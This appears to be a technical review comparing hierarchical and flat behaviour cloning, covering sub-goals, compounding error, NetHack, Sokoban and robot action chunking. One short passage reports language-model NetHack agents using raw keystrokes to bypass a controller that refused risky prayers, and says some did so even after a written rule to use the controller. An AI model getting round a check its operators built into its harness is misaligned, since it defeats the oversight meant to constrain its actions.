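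| BabyAI level | Demonstrations | Flat policy | LISA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoToSeq | 1,000 | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| GoToSeq | 10,000 | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| GoToSeq | 100,000 | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| SynthSeq | 1,000 | 42.3% | 46.3% |
| SynthSeq | 10,000 | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| SynthSeq | 100,000 | 64.2% | 61.2% |
| BossLevel | 1,000 | 44.5% | 49.1% |
| BossLevel | 10,000 | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| BossLevel | 100,000 | 72.0% | 69.8% |

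Averaged over the three levels, LISA leads by 6.2 percentage points with 1,000 demonstrations and by 0.8 with 10,000, and trails by 0.7 with 100,000. With so few test episodes, chance alone could move a score by about three points, so only the ten-point lead on GoToSeq is clearly more than noise.

This pattern fits the idea that sub-goals help by letting a policy reuse skills. A short skill, such as walking to a door, appears in many recordings even when each full instruction appears only once. With more data, the flat policy is trained on more combinations of skills directly. Containment explains the pattern less well. The flat policy still fails on 28% of BossLevel tasks after 100,000 demonstrations, which leaves many errors to contain, yet LISA does no better. However, some of those failures may come from misreading the instruction, which containment would not prevent.

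Garg and colleagues also varied how long LISA keeps a code, using 1,000 BossLevel demonstrations and a single run. Success was 32% with a new code at every step, 52% with one every five steps, and 47% with one every ten or fifty. The lower network's memory is always as long as the code lasts, so the version that chose a code at every step had no memory of earlier views in that network. This is a serious handicap in a world the agent can only partly see, so that version's lower success may not be evidence for committing to a sub-goal.

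LISA's largest gain was outside the grid worlds, on a simulated robot arm, where it succeeded in 66.7% of attempts and the flat policy in 33.3%. The 50,000 recordings came from a random policy, and people described afterwards what it had done. Each recording lasted only 20 steps, so errors had little time to compound. The result fits Zhou and Kao's suggestion that nearby goals are especially useful when the demonstrator wanders.

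### Sub-goals inside a flat network

The flat policy may also catch up because it forms its own sub-goals when given enough data. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for such sub-goals in networks trained only to predict what an expert does and sees next (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*).

Kobayashi and colleagues used a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight coloured cells. The expert has to step on the colours in a certain order, and a wrong colour ends the episode. The training data cover sixteen tasks, each made of three sub-goals, where a sub-goal is a fixed pair of colours. The recordings don't say which task the expert is performing. They trained ten six-layer transformers, each with 256,000 updates on batches of 1,024 recordings, but do not report the number of distinct recordings.

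They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the expert's current sub-goal from the network's internal activity. With four sub-goals, random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The probe's accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and 50% from roughly the middle onwards. Its confidence increased as an episode progressed, which makes sense because the expert's first few moves often fit several sub-goals.

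A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Kobayashi and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity and observed what the agent did. For each sub-goal, they trained a small linear adjustment to a middle layer while keeping the original network fixed. Switching these adjustments on in the right order made the agent complete a task of six sub-goals, twice as long as any in training, with a high success rate. None of the transitions between sub-goals in this task had appeared in the training data.

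The network could therefore carry out each sub-goal, and a small change was enough to select one. But Kobayashi and colleagues used sub-goal labels both to train the adjustments and to choose among them. Without this help, the flat network completed the new tasks only about once in a million attempts. That rate is not a fair measure of its copying error, because the network received no information about which task to perform. Picking six sub-goals at random would give the right sequence only once in 4,096 attempts, and the network tended to reproduce the orders it was trained on.

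A second network could find the sub-goals without labels. During training it reads the whole recording, including the future, and proposes a code $\tilde z_t$ at each step. A switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the old code to replace:

$$z_t=\beta_t\,\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

The code $z_t$ then determines the adjustment to the flat network. The training objective doesn't directly reward infrequent switching, but the switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to about 1 when the expert changed sub-goal. It learned this only when the flat network was trained first and then kept fixed. When both networks were trained together, the switch usually fired only once, at the start of the recording. Finding the sub-goals also worked better with clean demonstrations, which may be a problem when the experts are human.

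The control was far from perfect in a harder version with a simulated four-legged ant. Switching partway through an episode to a code for a particular colour raised the chance of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a transition missing from the training data, success rose from 10% to 24%.

*Flat* therefore describes how a policy is built and doesn't rule out sub-goals inside the network. Other cloned sequence models also learn more than the next action. Language models fine-tuned on example plans encode whether an action is valid in a form that a linear probe can read, according to *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026). But validity concerns the rules of a task, so this isn't evidence of sub-goals.

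If flat networks often form sub-goals, an explicit sub-goal layer should matter most when there is too little data for them to form their own. LISA's lead over its flat baseline shrinks as data increase, which fits this prediction, but nobody has checked whether that baseline contains sub-goals. An explicit layer also lets a designer hold a sub-goal fixed or replace it, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with their adjustments. In an ordinary flat network, the implied sub-goal can change at any step, including after a mistake.

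Such changes could matter for compounding error, but Kobayashi and colleagues ran the probes only on the expert's recordings, where the changes cannot be seen. The missing experiment is to push a flat policy off the expert's route and test whether the probe still finds the same sub-goal. If it did, the flat policy would already have much of the stability that an explicit layer is supposed to provide.

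## When does a sub-goal layer fail to help or add errors of its own?

A hierarchical policy can fail in ways a flat one cannot. It can pursue the wrong sub-goal, hand over in a state the next sub-policy wasn't trained on, or stop a sub-policy at the wrong moment. It may also lack the sub-goal a situation calls for. In experiments on the dungeon game NetHack and on puzzles such as Sokoban, some hierarchies did badly, or no better than flat methods. It is often hard to tell which part of the hierarchy was responsible.

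### Unfamiliar layouts

The sub-goals themselves can become unreliable in an unfamiliar layout. In *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024) trained one network to propose a Sokoban board several moves ahead and another to choose the moves towards it. Both learned by imitation, and a search program then explored the proposals. On familiar kinds of board, even a version with sub-goals twice as far ahead beat every search over single moves. On unfamiliar layouts, that version's performance collapsed, although the other sub-goal methods still beat the single-move searches.

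Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to distant boards being harder to predict, which makes more of the proposals impossible or out of reach. A flat policy in Sokoban avoids proposing impossible moves because it chooses only from the moves that exist, though it can still choose a bad one. The containment bound favours longer sub-goals at the upper level because they leave fewer choices to make, but it holds the error rate of each choice fixed. If that rate rises with distance, and rises faster in new layouts, the best sub-goal length for the training mazes may be too long for the test mazes.

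A meta-controller that picks sub-goals from a short list is less prone to this problem. It can still choose "east" in a room with no eastern door, but it cannot generate a board position that no sequence of moves would produce.

### The same labels can help one network and hurt another

NetHack is a much larger grid-based game, in which a character explores more than 50 levels of a dungeon that changes with every game. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) compared flat and hierarchical cloning on it. The expert was AutoAscend, the hand-written program that won a NetHack competition in 2021.

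AutoAscend divides its play among eleven strategies, such as fighting monsters, finding safe food and exploring. At every step, a controller decides which strategy supplies the next action. Piterbarg and colleagues added about a dozen lines to the program to record the active strategy, which gave them exact sub-goal labels without human annotation. There are thirteen labels: the eleven strategies, a start-up routine and a label for the rare steps with no recorded strategy. The data set contains 109,907 games and 3.24 billion steps, and the median game lasts 27,496 steps.

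The hierarchical clone first predicts the strategy, and this prediction selects one of thirteen small networks to choose the action. It predicts the strategy again before every action, so it never commits to one and has no termination rule. During training, the clone's own prediction also determines which action network learns from a given step, whereas in h-BC the expert's label determines this. The clone gets some practice with wrong predictions, but a wrong prediction also trains an action network on an example that belongs to another strategy.

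Piterbarg and colleagues tried this design with an LSTM, which carries a running memory of the game, and with a network that combined an LSTM and a transformer. The flat version of the combined network had about 51 million parameters. They trained every version six times, for 48 hours each time on a single GPU, and tested it on 1,024 new games.

| Player | Mean score, flat | Mean score, hierarchical | Median score, flat | Median score, hierarchical |
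| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 658 | 931 | 403 | 614 |
| Transformer with LSTM | 1,318 | 1,151 | 914 | 731 |

Hierarchy raised the LSTM's mean score by 41% but lowered the stronger transformer's by 13%, a statistically significant drop. These results fit the paper's conclusion that hierarchy can help models that underfit and hurt models that overfit. The LSTM's scores were still rising with more training, whereas the transformer's scores on new games peaked early and then fell, even as its training loss kept improving. The results run counter to the claim in the paper's introduction that hierarchical cloning performs better if the model has adequate capacity.

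One possible reason is that the labels split a difficult problem into thirteen easier ones, which helps a network that underfits the data. A network that already memorises its data doesn't need this simplification, and thirteen separate action networks may give it more capacity to memorise. Piterbarg and colleagues did not test this explanation. It is also somewhat at odds with the BabyAI results for LISA, where the hierarchy did best with the fewest demonstrations, when overfitting is usually worst. However, LISA uses one lower network for all its skills, so training on one skill can more easily improve another.

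The 41% gain has the same weakness as the maze comparison by Le and colleagues, because only the hierarchical learner received the extra labels. Piterbarg and colleagues enlarged the final layers of the flat LSTM and found no significant difference, so extra parameters in those layers do not by themselves explain the gain. They did not train a flat network to predict the strategy as a side task, which would have shown whether the gain came from the labels or from dividing the policy into parts.

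Even the best clone, the flat transformer, reached only about 15% of AutoAscend's mean score of 8,556. Most of the clones' games ended on the first level of the dungeon. In a more detailed test of the best run of each type, the hierarchical transformer survived for 7,568 turns on average, compared with 6,088 for the flat one, but it did not score higher. Compounding error could explain much of the gap to AutoAscend, since one mistake can end a game that lasts thousands of steps. But the study doesn't compare the clones' accuracy on AutoAscend's states with their accuracy on the states they reached themselves.

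Adding reinforcement learning changed the ranking. The hierarchical LSTM then had the highest mean score (1,551), and the two transformer versions scored about the same (1,346 with hierarchy and 1,326 without). Only the action networks learned from the reward, while the part that chose the strategy still learned by imitation.

### What has happened on NetHack since

Piterbarg and colleagues found that scores levelled off near 1,000 as they increased the number of recorded games to 100,000, and concluded that scale alone would not be enough. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) that flat cloning could still improve considerably. They collected about 55 billion steps from AutoAscend and matched the network's size to the amount of data. Their best agent scored at least 1.7 times as much as earlier neural agents but fell short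 of AutoAscend, which averaged about 17,000 in their set-up.

Scores rose smoothly with the amount of computation in these experiments. The earlier comparison of flat and hierarchical clones was limited to 48 hours on one GPU, so their ranking could change with more computation. The larger experiment included no hierarchical clones.

According to *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, a hand-written program was still the best NetHack player at the end of 2024. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained hierarchical agents by reinforcement learning on 30 billion frames, and these agents clearly beat flat ones. This is evidence for hierarchy when an agent learns from a reward, but hierarchy can help such an agent in ways that a clone doesn't need, such as by improving exploration.

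More recent work replaces the learned sub-policies with code. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, wrote 78 skills for NetHack, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range, and asked 14 language models to choose among them without any extra training. They estimated progress through the game with a *BALROG* measure that uses human games to convert an agent's dungeon and experience levels into a percentage. Skills nearly tripled the average model's progress, from 0.69% with single actions to 1.98%, but left the models very far from finishing the game. With both skills and single actions, the average was 1.88%.

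### When the right sub-goal does not exist

Cupiał and colleagues directly tested the effect of missing sub-goals by removing one family of skills at a time from the same library and retesting one of the models, Gemma-4-31B. Losing an essential family could severely limit an agent that had only skills, but it generally did less harm to an agent that could also take single actions.

In one game played by GPT-5, for example, the agent was in a vault where a guard wanted it to drop its gold, but the skill library had no skill for doing so. After several useless skill calls, the agent dropped the gold with single actions, walked out along the exit corridor and went back to using skills.

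This is the representation error that Yang, Hu and colleagues describe. A cloned hierarchy would have the same error if its designer left out a necessary sub-goal and none of its sub-policies had learned the missing behaviour.

Single actions also let an agent bypass a skill that would have protected it. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a NetHack agent that combines Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, with a controller program. Praying in NetHack heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently, and the controller refuses risky prayers. In an early game, the agent prayed through raw keystrokes, which skipped the check, and died with a score of 576. By a later game, it had a written rule to pray only through the controller. It waited for permission, healed fully and finished with 25,822. Some later agents still bypassed the check and died. The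 two scores come from single games, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the check.

These agents were not cloned from a NetHack expert, so their results show what can happen to a hierarchy, but not how often it happens in cloning. Cupiał and colleagues also trained two smaller models by imitation to copy a larger model's skill choices from 1,024 games. This more than doubled the smaller models' progress, to about 3.4% and 3.5%. But these clones were trained only to choose skills, so there is no flat clone to compare them with.

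### Four properties that favour sub-goals in a search

Zawalski and colleagues asked more generally when sub-goals are worthwhile. They used the Rubik's Cube, Sokoban, the sliding-tile puzzle and inequality proofs, with about 500,000 recorded solutions for each. The flat methods searched over single moves, and a cloned policy suggested the most promising ones. The flat and sub-goal searches used the same value function, which estimates the distance to the solution.

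They also counted every state that a method visited, including those between sub-goals, which avoids the problem with node counts in the HIPS experiments. Under this stricter count, HIPS generally failed to solve the puzzles within a reasonable budget. Other sub-goal methods did well, but their advantage depended on four properties of the problem.

Sub-goals can help a search when values are hard to estimate, but this benefit does not carry over to a clone that acts without a value function. When Zawalski and colleagues added random noise to the value function, the flat searches got steadily worse, in some cases falling to 0%, while one sub-goal method still solved 40% to 90% of the puzzles with completely random values. They also calculated that a search choosing the best-looking of three options under heavy noise would advance about 0.175 moves per action with eight-move sub-goals, compared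 with 0.025 with single moves. The noise argument from Park and colleagues is similar and has the same limit.

Sub-goal search lost its lead on the Rubik's Cube when all the recordings came from one solving method. It was far ahead when the recordings came from a mixture of four methods, whose solutions ranged from about 20 moves to nearly 200. The mixture made the value function unreliable, with estimates ranging from 14 to 90 moves for fully scrambled cubes. To follow one of the longer methods, a search had to get through about 30 moves during which the estimated distance to the solution increased. Five sub-goals of six moves each could cover those 30 moves.

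Mixed recordings might also make a flat clone switch methods halfway through, as with the travelling salesman demonstrations. But in the cube experiment, the advantage of sub-goals came mainly from the value function, so the experiment is not evidence that sub-goals would prevent such switching.

**Many similar actions.** When Zawalski and colleagues gave the Rubik's Cube 100 copies of each move, success rates fell below 35% for every flat search but hardly changed for the sub-goal methods. The flat searches considered only the highest-rated actions in each state, which were now mostly copies of one another. A clone without search takes only one action in each state, so duplicate alternatives don't hurt it.

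In Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner can create a dead end, a state from which the puzzle can't be solved. Dead ends made up 13.7% to 22.0% of the states in flat searches and 8.9% to 12.7% in sub-goal searches, and longer sub-goals reduced the rate. The recordings contain only successful solutions, so the value function never learns to give dead ends low values. Sub-goal search relies less on those values and more on the cloned policy, which has learned only from moves that led to a solution.

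Of the four properties, dead ends matter most to a clone, because it can't go back and try another branch. But a flat clone doesn't use the value function either, so it already has the protection that Zawalski and colleagues describe. Their measurements don't show that a hierarchical clone would push fewer boxes into corners than a flat one.

Zawalski and colleagues also question the common belief that hierarchies handle long tasks better. When all the cube recordings came from the beginner's method, whose solutions typically take 150 to 200 moves, the best flat search did about as well as the best sub-goal search.

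### Wrong sub-goals, bad hand-offs and wrong terminations

In the dead-end experiments, the network was given a board with a trapped box and proposed a sub-goal where the box was free again, which no legal move could achieve. The low-level policy could not reach it, so the search abandoned that branch. An agent without search might have kept trying until its time ran out, as the BabyAI agent did with its blue box, but Zawalski and colleagues tested sub-goals only with search.

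Wrong sub-goals are a plausible cause of the NetHack clones' failures, but nobody has measured their effect. Piterbarg and colleagues report scores but not how often the predicted strategy matched AutoAscend's. Even at 99% accuracy, a clone would choose the wrong strategy about 275 times in a game of median length. Some of these errors would be harmless, because two strategies can call for the same action. In BabyAI, Hu and Clune separated errors in choosing sub-goals from errors in choosing actions by giving their agent the expert's thoughts. An equivalent test in NetHack would supply the correct strategy at each step and measure how much the score improved.

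None of these studies measures how much hand-offs hurt performance. In the NetHack clone, all thirteen action networks receive the same summary of the game so far, so a change of strategy doesn't erase the agent's memory. But an action network may still make more mistakes just after it takes over, in situations that another network's errors have created. This could be tested by comparing each action network's accuracy in the first few steps of a strategy with its accuracy later on, both in the recordings and in the clone's own games. A larger drop at the switch in the clone's games would point to bad hand-offs. The robot kitchens of Wagh and colleagues provide much more direct evidence that hand-offs can fail.

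There is even less evidence here of errors from wrong terminations. The NetHack clone chooses a strategy at every step, so a switch at the wrong time is just another wrong choice of strategy. In the puzzles, a program can check exactly whether the current board matches the proposed one. The skills that Cupiał and colleagues wrote do have a stopping rule, returning control when they finish or when something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health. In one game, the skill for ranged combat returned control without doing anything, and GPT-5 had to throw a javelin using single actions. This shows that a skill can stop before it has done its job, but not how often that happens.

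## Is a shorter decision horizon the reason hierarchy helps?

Hierarchy is usually said to help because an agent that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to err. This applies to the meta-controller, which makes only three choices in the four-room building, but the sub-policies still choose all twenty moves. A shorter horizon at the upper level therefore reduces error only if the lower level is reliable, or if its mistakes end at the next hand-off, as the containment argument assumes.

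Grid-world studies rarely isolate the effect of a shorter decision horizon. Thought Cloning beat plain BC in BabyAI while choosing a new thought at every step, so sub-goal labels can help without a shorter horizon. This leaves open whether a shorter horizon would also have helped. Robotics researchers have run more controlled tests, using a simpler way to make decisions less often.

### Committing to several actions

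In *action chunking*, a policy predicts the next $k$ actions from one observation, and the agent carries out some or all of them before it observes again. With $k=7$, a single prediction could take the agent from its starting cell through the first door of the building. If the agent carries out all seven moves and the second is wrong, it makes the remaining five starting from the wrong cell.

A sub-policy pursuing the sub-goal "east" observes the state before every move, so it can respond to a mistake. It runs until it reaches the sub-goal, whereas a chunk ends after a fixed number of actions. Chunking reduces how often the whole policy decides, while sub-goals do this only for the upper level, so chunking more directly tests whether a shorter decision horizon is the reason hierarchy helps.

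A shorter decision horizon reduces mistakes only if predicting a chunk of moves together is more reliable than predicting them one at a time. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each decision is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. A policy that decides at every step makes at least one mistake in 63% of episodes. A policy that makes ten decisions, each covering ten moves, does so in only 10%, provided each decision is still wrong 1% of the time. But a chunk is right only if all ten of its moves are right. If each move still has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 63% of episodes still contain a mistake.

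### Why looking less often can be safer

With continuous actions, chunking can help for a different reason. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that it can prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable without feedback. To define this, take two copies of the system, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The system is stable in the required sense if, for some $C\ge1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

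$$\|x_t-x'_t\|\le C\rho^{t-1}\|x_1-x'_1\|+C\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-j}\|u_j-u'_j\|$$

The effect of any difference in the starting state or an action then shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ at each step. A badly trained policy can undo this stability by responding wrongly to a deviation.

For example, suppose any deviation from the expert's path halves at each step if the policy doesn't respond to it. A clone responds in the wrong direction and adds 0.7 times the current deviation. If the clone observes the state and responds at every step, the deviation grows by 20% per step, because $0.5+0.7=1.2$. After twenty steps it is 38 times its original size.

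The clone now plans five actions at a time. It uses an incorrect model in which each deviation shrinks to 40% of its size per step, so its planned responses are 0.7, 0.28, 0.112 and so on times the deviation at the start of the chunk. In the real system, the deviation first rises to 1.2 times its starting size, then falls to 0.88, 0.55, 0.32 and finally 0.18. After four such chunks, only about a thousandth of it remains. The clone's response is as wrong as before, but the clone reacts to the effects of that response only once every five steps.

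The general theorem assumes that the learned policy is stable under some model of the system, which need not be the true one. If the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is at most a constant, independent of $T$, times the policy's squared error on the expert's data. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system, and chunks longer than that add little. If the number of decisions were what mattered, we would expect longer chunks to keep helping.

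Experiments fit the stability account. On Tool Hang, a difficult simulated robot-arm task, the researchers trained clones on 100 trajectories from a deterministic expert that saw the complete state. Success rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer chunks. Training the network to predict longer chunks had much less effect if the robot still took a new observation at every step. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure that isn't stable without feedback, chunking made performance much worse. Robot arms are often stable in the sense the account requires, because their motors correct small position errors.

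The paper also describes a way to control compounding error without making decisions less often. The experimenter adds noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but records the actions the expert intended. The recordings show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. When a smooth policy is trained on a mixture of recordings made with and without added noise, its error grows at most in proportion to $T$. This holds even in systems that need feedback to stay stable, provided the expert stabilises them. On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well as DAgger.

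The stability theorem is of little use in a simple grid world, where nothing makes a deviation shrink. In an open room, an agent that is one cell too far south will stay one cell too far south if it carries out the expert's remaining moves without checking its position.

### Deciding at every step from an old observation

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* tests the horizon explanation more directly. The researchers trained a network to predict 20 actions from one observation, then ran the same network in four ways:

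- The ordinary policy looked at every step and used only the first predicted action.
- The chunked policy carried out up to ten actions before looking again.
- The delayed policy made a new decision at every step, but from an observation a fixed number of steps old.
- The random-delay policy also decided at every step, from an observation between zero and nine steps old that it picked at random.

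For instance, if the observation is five steps old, the delayed policy uses the sixth action in the predicted sequence. It decides as often as the ordinary policy, so its decision horizon is no shorter.

The Libero-90 benchmark has 90 simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and Libero-10 is a smaller set from the same family. The other tasks in this table come from Robomimic, where one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations per task. For Robomimic, the table shows the best of the chunk lengths and fixed delays the researchers tried.

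| Task | Ordinary | Chunked | Fixed delay | Random delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy beat chunking without shortening the horizon. On Tool Hang, it achieved half of chunking's gain over the ordinary policy, and the random-delay policy achieved nearly all of it. A shorter horizon therefore can't be the main reason chunking succeeds on these tasks.

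Averaged over Libero-90, the network predicted the demonstrator's action best from an observation about ten steps old, partly because people pause. In one Libero task, the demonstrators moved the robot's hand down to a drawer handle, waited for several steps, and then pulled. While the hand is still, the current image doesn't show how long it has been waiting, so an ordinary clone can only learn to pull with some probability at each step. An observation from before the pause gives the policy more information about when to pull.

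These pauses are an example of *non-Markovian* behaviour, where the expert's action depends on the past as well as on the current observation. But tasks with more of this behaviour did not benefit much more from chunking. Some tasks also benefited greatly even though the ordinary policy predicted the expert's actions about as well as any delayed policy did. The researchers therefore looked for a second effect in how errors compound.

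### How a delay slows compounding

In their example, the expert moves one unit forward in a plane at each step. The clone also drifts sideways, by $\varepsilon$ plus its current distance from the expert's path. Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the clone's error on the expert's path, not the probability of a wrong action. When the clone acts for itself, its distance from that path grows from $\varepsilon$ to $3\varepsilon$ to $7\varepsilon$, and reaches $(2^t-1)\varepsilon$ after $t$ steps.

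With chunks of $k$ actions, the sideways drift stays the same until the clone looks again. After $i$ chunks the deviation is $((k+1)^i-1)\varepsilon$. With observations $d$ steps old, each new deviation $\delta_{t+1}$ depends partly on a much earlier and smaller one:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\delta_{t-d}+\varepsilon$$

After twenty steps, the deviation is about 1,050,000 times $\varepsilon$ for the ordinary clone, 120 times $\varepsilon$ with chunks of ten, and 250 times $\varepsilon$ with observations five steps old. The delayed clone made twenty decisions, as many as the ordinary one, but each error took longer to affect later actions.

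More generally, the researchers prove the same upper bound, proportional to $(k+1)^{T/k}\varepsilon$, for chunks of $k$ actions and for a delay of $k$ steps. The proof assumes that neither the system nor the policy amplifies differences in its input, and that the policy predicts the expert's actions as well from old observations as from current ones. For fixed $k$, the bound still grows exponentially in $T$, so it is much weaker than the result for stable systems. If each action sets the robot's next position, similar arguments give an error of order $T^2\varepsilon$ for the ordinary policy and $T^2\varepsilon/k$ for the chunked and delayed policies.

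These proofs depend on small deviations that feed back into later actions, and a discrete grid world has no such deviations. After a wrong move in the four-room building, a delay does more harm because the agent keeps acting for several steps as if it were still on the route. In a maze with lava, it might die during those steps.

### Many predictors in one network

The theorems don't explain why a fixed delay did worse than chunking on Tool Hang. The researchers suggest that a chunked policy works like an *ensemble*, a group of models whose different errors partly cancel out. During training, the network learns to predict each action separately from the current observation and from each of the previous 19. A policy with a fixed delay always uses the observation from the same number of steps earlier, while a chunked policy uses several delays in turn.

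The random-delay policy supports this idea because it also uses several relationships but never commits to a sequence. In another test, the researchers kept the usual pattern of chunks but sampled each of the ten actions separately, so the actions no longer came from one coherent plan. Success on Tool Hang stayed at 75.2%.

Real ensembles of five separately trained networks did better still. Their success rate on Tool Hang was 87.6% with chunking and 84.9% with a fixed delay. On Transport it was 41.5% and 38.9%, compared with 12.6% for a single chunked network. So five networks that decided at every step beat one that decided every ten steps, though they took five times as much computation to train.

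One result is hard to reconcile with the ensemble explanation. Averaging the network's predictions from ten different observations made them more accurate on held-out Robomimic data, but the success rate on Tool Hang was only 42.2%. Random switching worked much better, perhaps because it also helps a robot escape a mistake it would otherwise repeat.

Tests on a real robot arm gave the same ranking. With 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, a fixed delay beat the ordinary policy but generally fell short of chunking. The random-delay policy matched or beat chunking. These experiments all used 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies could no longer replace chunking, but performance improved greatly when the researchers treated each group of five actions as one. Grouping suits that speed because people don't make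 new decisions 50 times a second.

### Commitment as a substitute for memory

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* varied the expert instead of the delay. Its clones saw the last two camera frames and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of these the robot carried out before looking again. In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a table leg and screw it into the table top. Clones trained on a person's demonstrations did best when they carried out six actions before looking again, while clones trained on a program whose actions depended only on what the clone could see did best with one.

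When the researchers then gave the program human-like habits, such as pauses of hidden length and repeated attempts to line up the leg, committing to several actions became useful again. Three other simulated tasks showed the same difference between demonstrations from humans and those from an expert that used only the current situation.

With only 100 demonstrations, even clones of the simple program did best with four actions at a time, because of compounding error. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best number of actions only slightly, and three rounds of HG-DAgger with 40 corrections each also had little effect. Corrections from the program with human-like habits contained the same hidden pauses and repetitions, so the clone couldn't learn from them when to stop waiting.

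A longer memory did remove the need to commit to several actions before looking again. On the human furniture demonstrations, clones that saw the last 16 or 20 frames did best when they looked again after one or two actions. When a real robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, a clone that saw two frames succeeded in 50% of attempts when it carried out two actions at a time and 75% when it carried out eight. A clone that saw eight frames succeeded in 90% of attempts with two actions and 60% with eight. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the better choice also switched with longer memory in a second task, sliding paper into a small bag.

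These findings conflict with the earlier Tool Hang result, where chunking helped even though the expert was deterministic and saw the full state. The researchers suggest two reasons. The earlier clones were trained on at most 100 demonstrations, which leaves more room for compounding error. The expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and discarding its failures could make the remaining demonstrations look non-Markovian. Neither explanation has been tested directly on that task.

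*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* uses a small grid world to show how a lack of memory can hurt a cloned policy. An agent starts at a random point on a line of 1,000 cells and has to reach either end within 1,000 steps. The expert chooses a direction at random and keeps going. A demonstration that passes through cell $x$ heading right must have started to the left of that cell, so about $x/1000$ of the recorded moves there go right. A clone that sees only its current cell copies those proportions and often turns back. It reaches an end in time in about 86% of episodes, while the expert always does.

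A sub-goal such as "right end", held until the agent arrives, would solve this problem and reduce the upper level's decisions to one. Showing the clone its previous move would also solve it, without changing the number of decisions. Sub-goals help here because they store the expert's intention. The same could be true of the travelling salesman puzzles, where the expert visited the cities in random order. In the four-room building, the expert always takes the same shortest route and has no hidden intention to store, so this benefit should disappear.

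### What flat agents can match when they learn from rewards

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) made another set of controlled comparisons. They tested hierarchical and flat reinforcement learning agents on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged ant had to find its way through a maze or push a block. The hierarchical agents solved tasks on which the flat agents made almost no progress.

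To find out why, they trained a flat "shadow" agent on batches in which 30% of the data came from the hierarchical agent, so the flat agent didn't have to discover everything for itself. It also used *multi-step rewards*, adding up the rewards from several real steps before relying on its own estimate of what would follow. With three-step rewards, the flat agent performed about as well as the hierarchical one on three of the tasks and slightly worse on the fourth.

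Nachum and colleagues then designed two ways for flat agents to explore. One agent alternated between seeking the reward and heading for random locations. Another switched at random among five separately trained policies. Each matched the hierarchical agents on all but one of the tasks, and both usually did better when they kept to one policy for several steps before switching. Keeping to one policy for a while therefore helped the agents explore, but they didn't need an upper level to choose the policy.

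Neither of these benefits carries over to BC, which doesn't explore and has no rewards to add up. Separate networks for the different policies also consistently worked better than one shared network with several outputs, and this benefit might carry over. If so, it would be an advantage of hierarchical cloning unrelated to the horizon, though the NetHack results show that dividing a clone into parts can also hurt performance.

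Even in reinforcement learning, exploration can't be the whole explanation, because hierarchies also help agents that learn only from recordings. In that setting, a flat policy can still capture much of the benefit. Zhou and Kao showed this by training a flat policy to imitate a low-level policy that was given good sub-goals. They took these sub-goals from later states in the same recordings and gave more weight to the ones that brought the agent closer to the final goal.

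On the largest ant maze, Zhou and Kao report 73% success for this flat policy and 65% for the hierarchical method it imitates. On the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, the flat policy reached 35% and the hierarchical method 12%. The hierarchical method scored one percentage point higher in the medium humanoid maze and three points higher in the large one. Since the flat policy decides at every step, its success can't come from making fewer decisions at test time. Plain goal-conditioned cloning scored 0% in both of the largest mazes, but it lacked the value function as well as the sub-goals, so this result doesn't show what sub-goals alone would add to cloning.

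### When a sub-goal adds information

GHOST (June 2026) found that, on robots, a policy with predicted sub-goals beat a flat diffusion policy. This is compatible with the evidence from delayed policies, because a delay changes only which observation the policy uses, while a predicted sub-goal also gives the low-level policy a target. Learning to predict sub-goals also adds a training task. A sub-goal policy therefore differs from a flat one in several ways, and a better result doesn't show that the shorter upper-level horizon was responsible.

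The robot studies of chunking can't settle the question for sub-goals either. They show that committing to actions can help for reasons other than a shorter horizon, but a chunk, unlike a sub-goal, has no completion test or hand-off at a doorway. If every doorway returns the agent to a familiar state, sub-goals could still confine errors as the containment bound describes.

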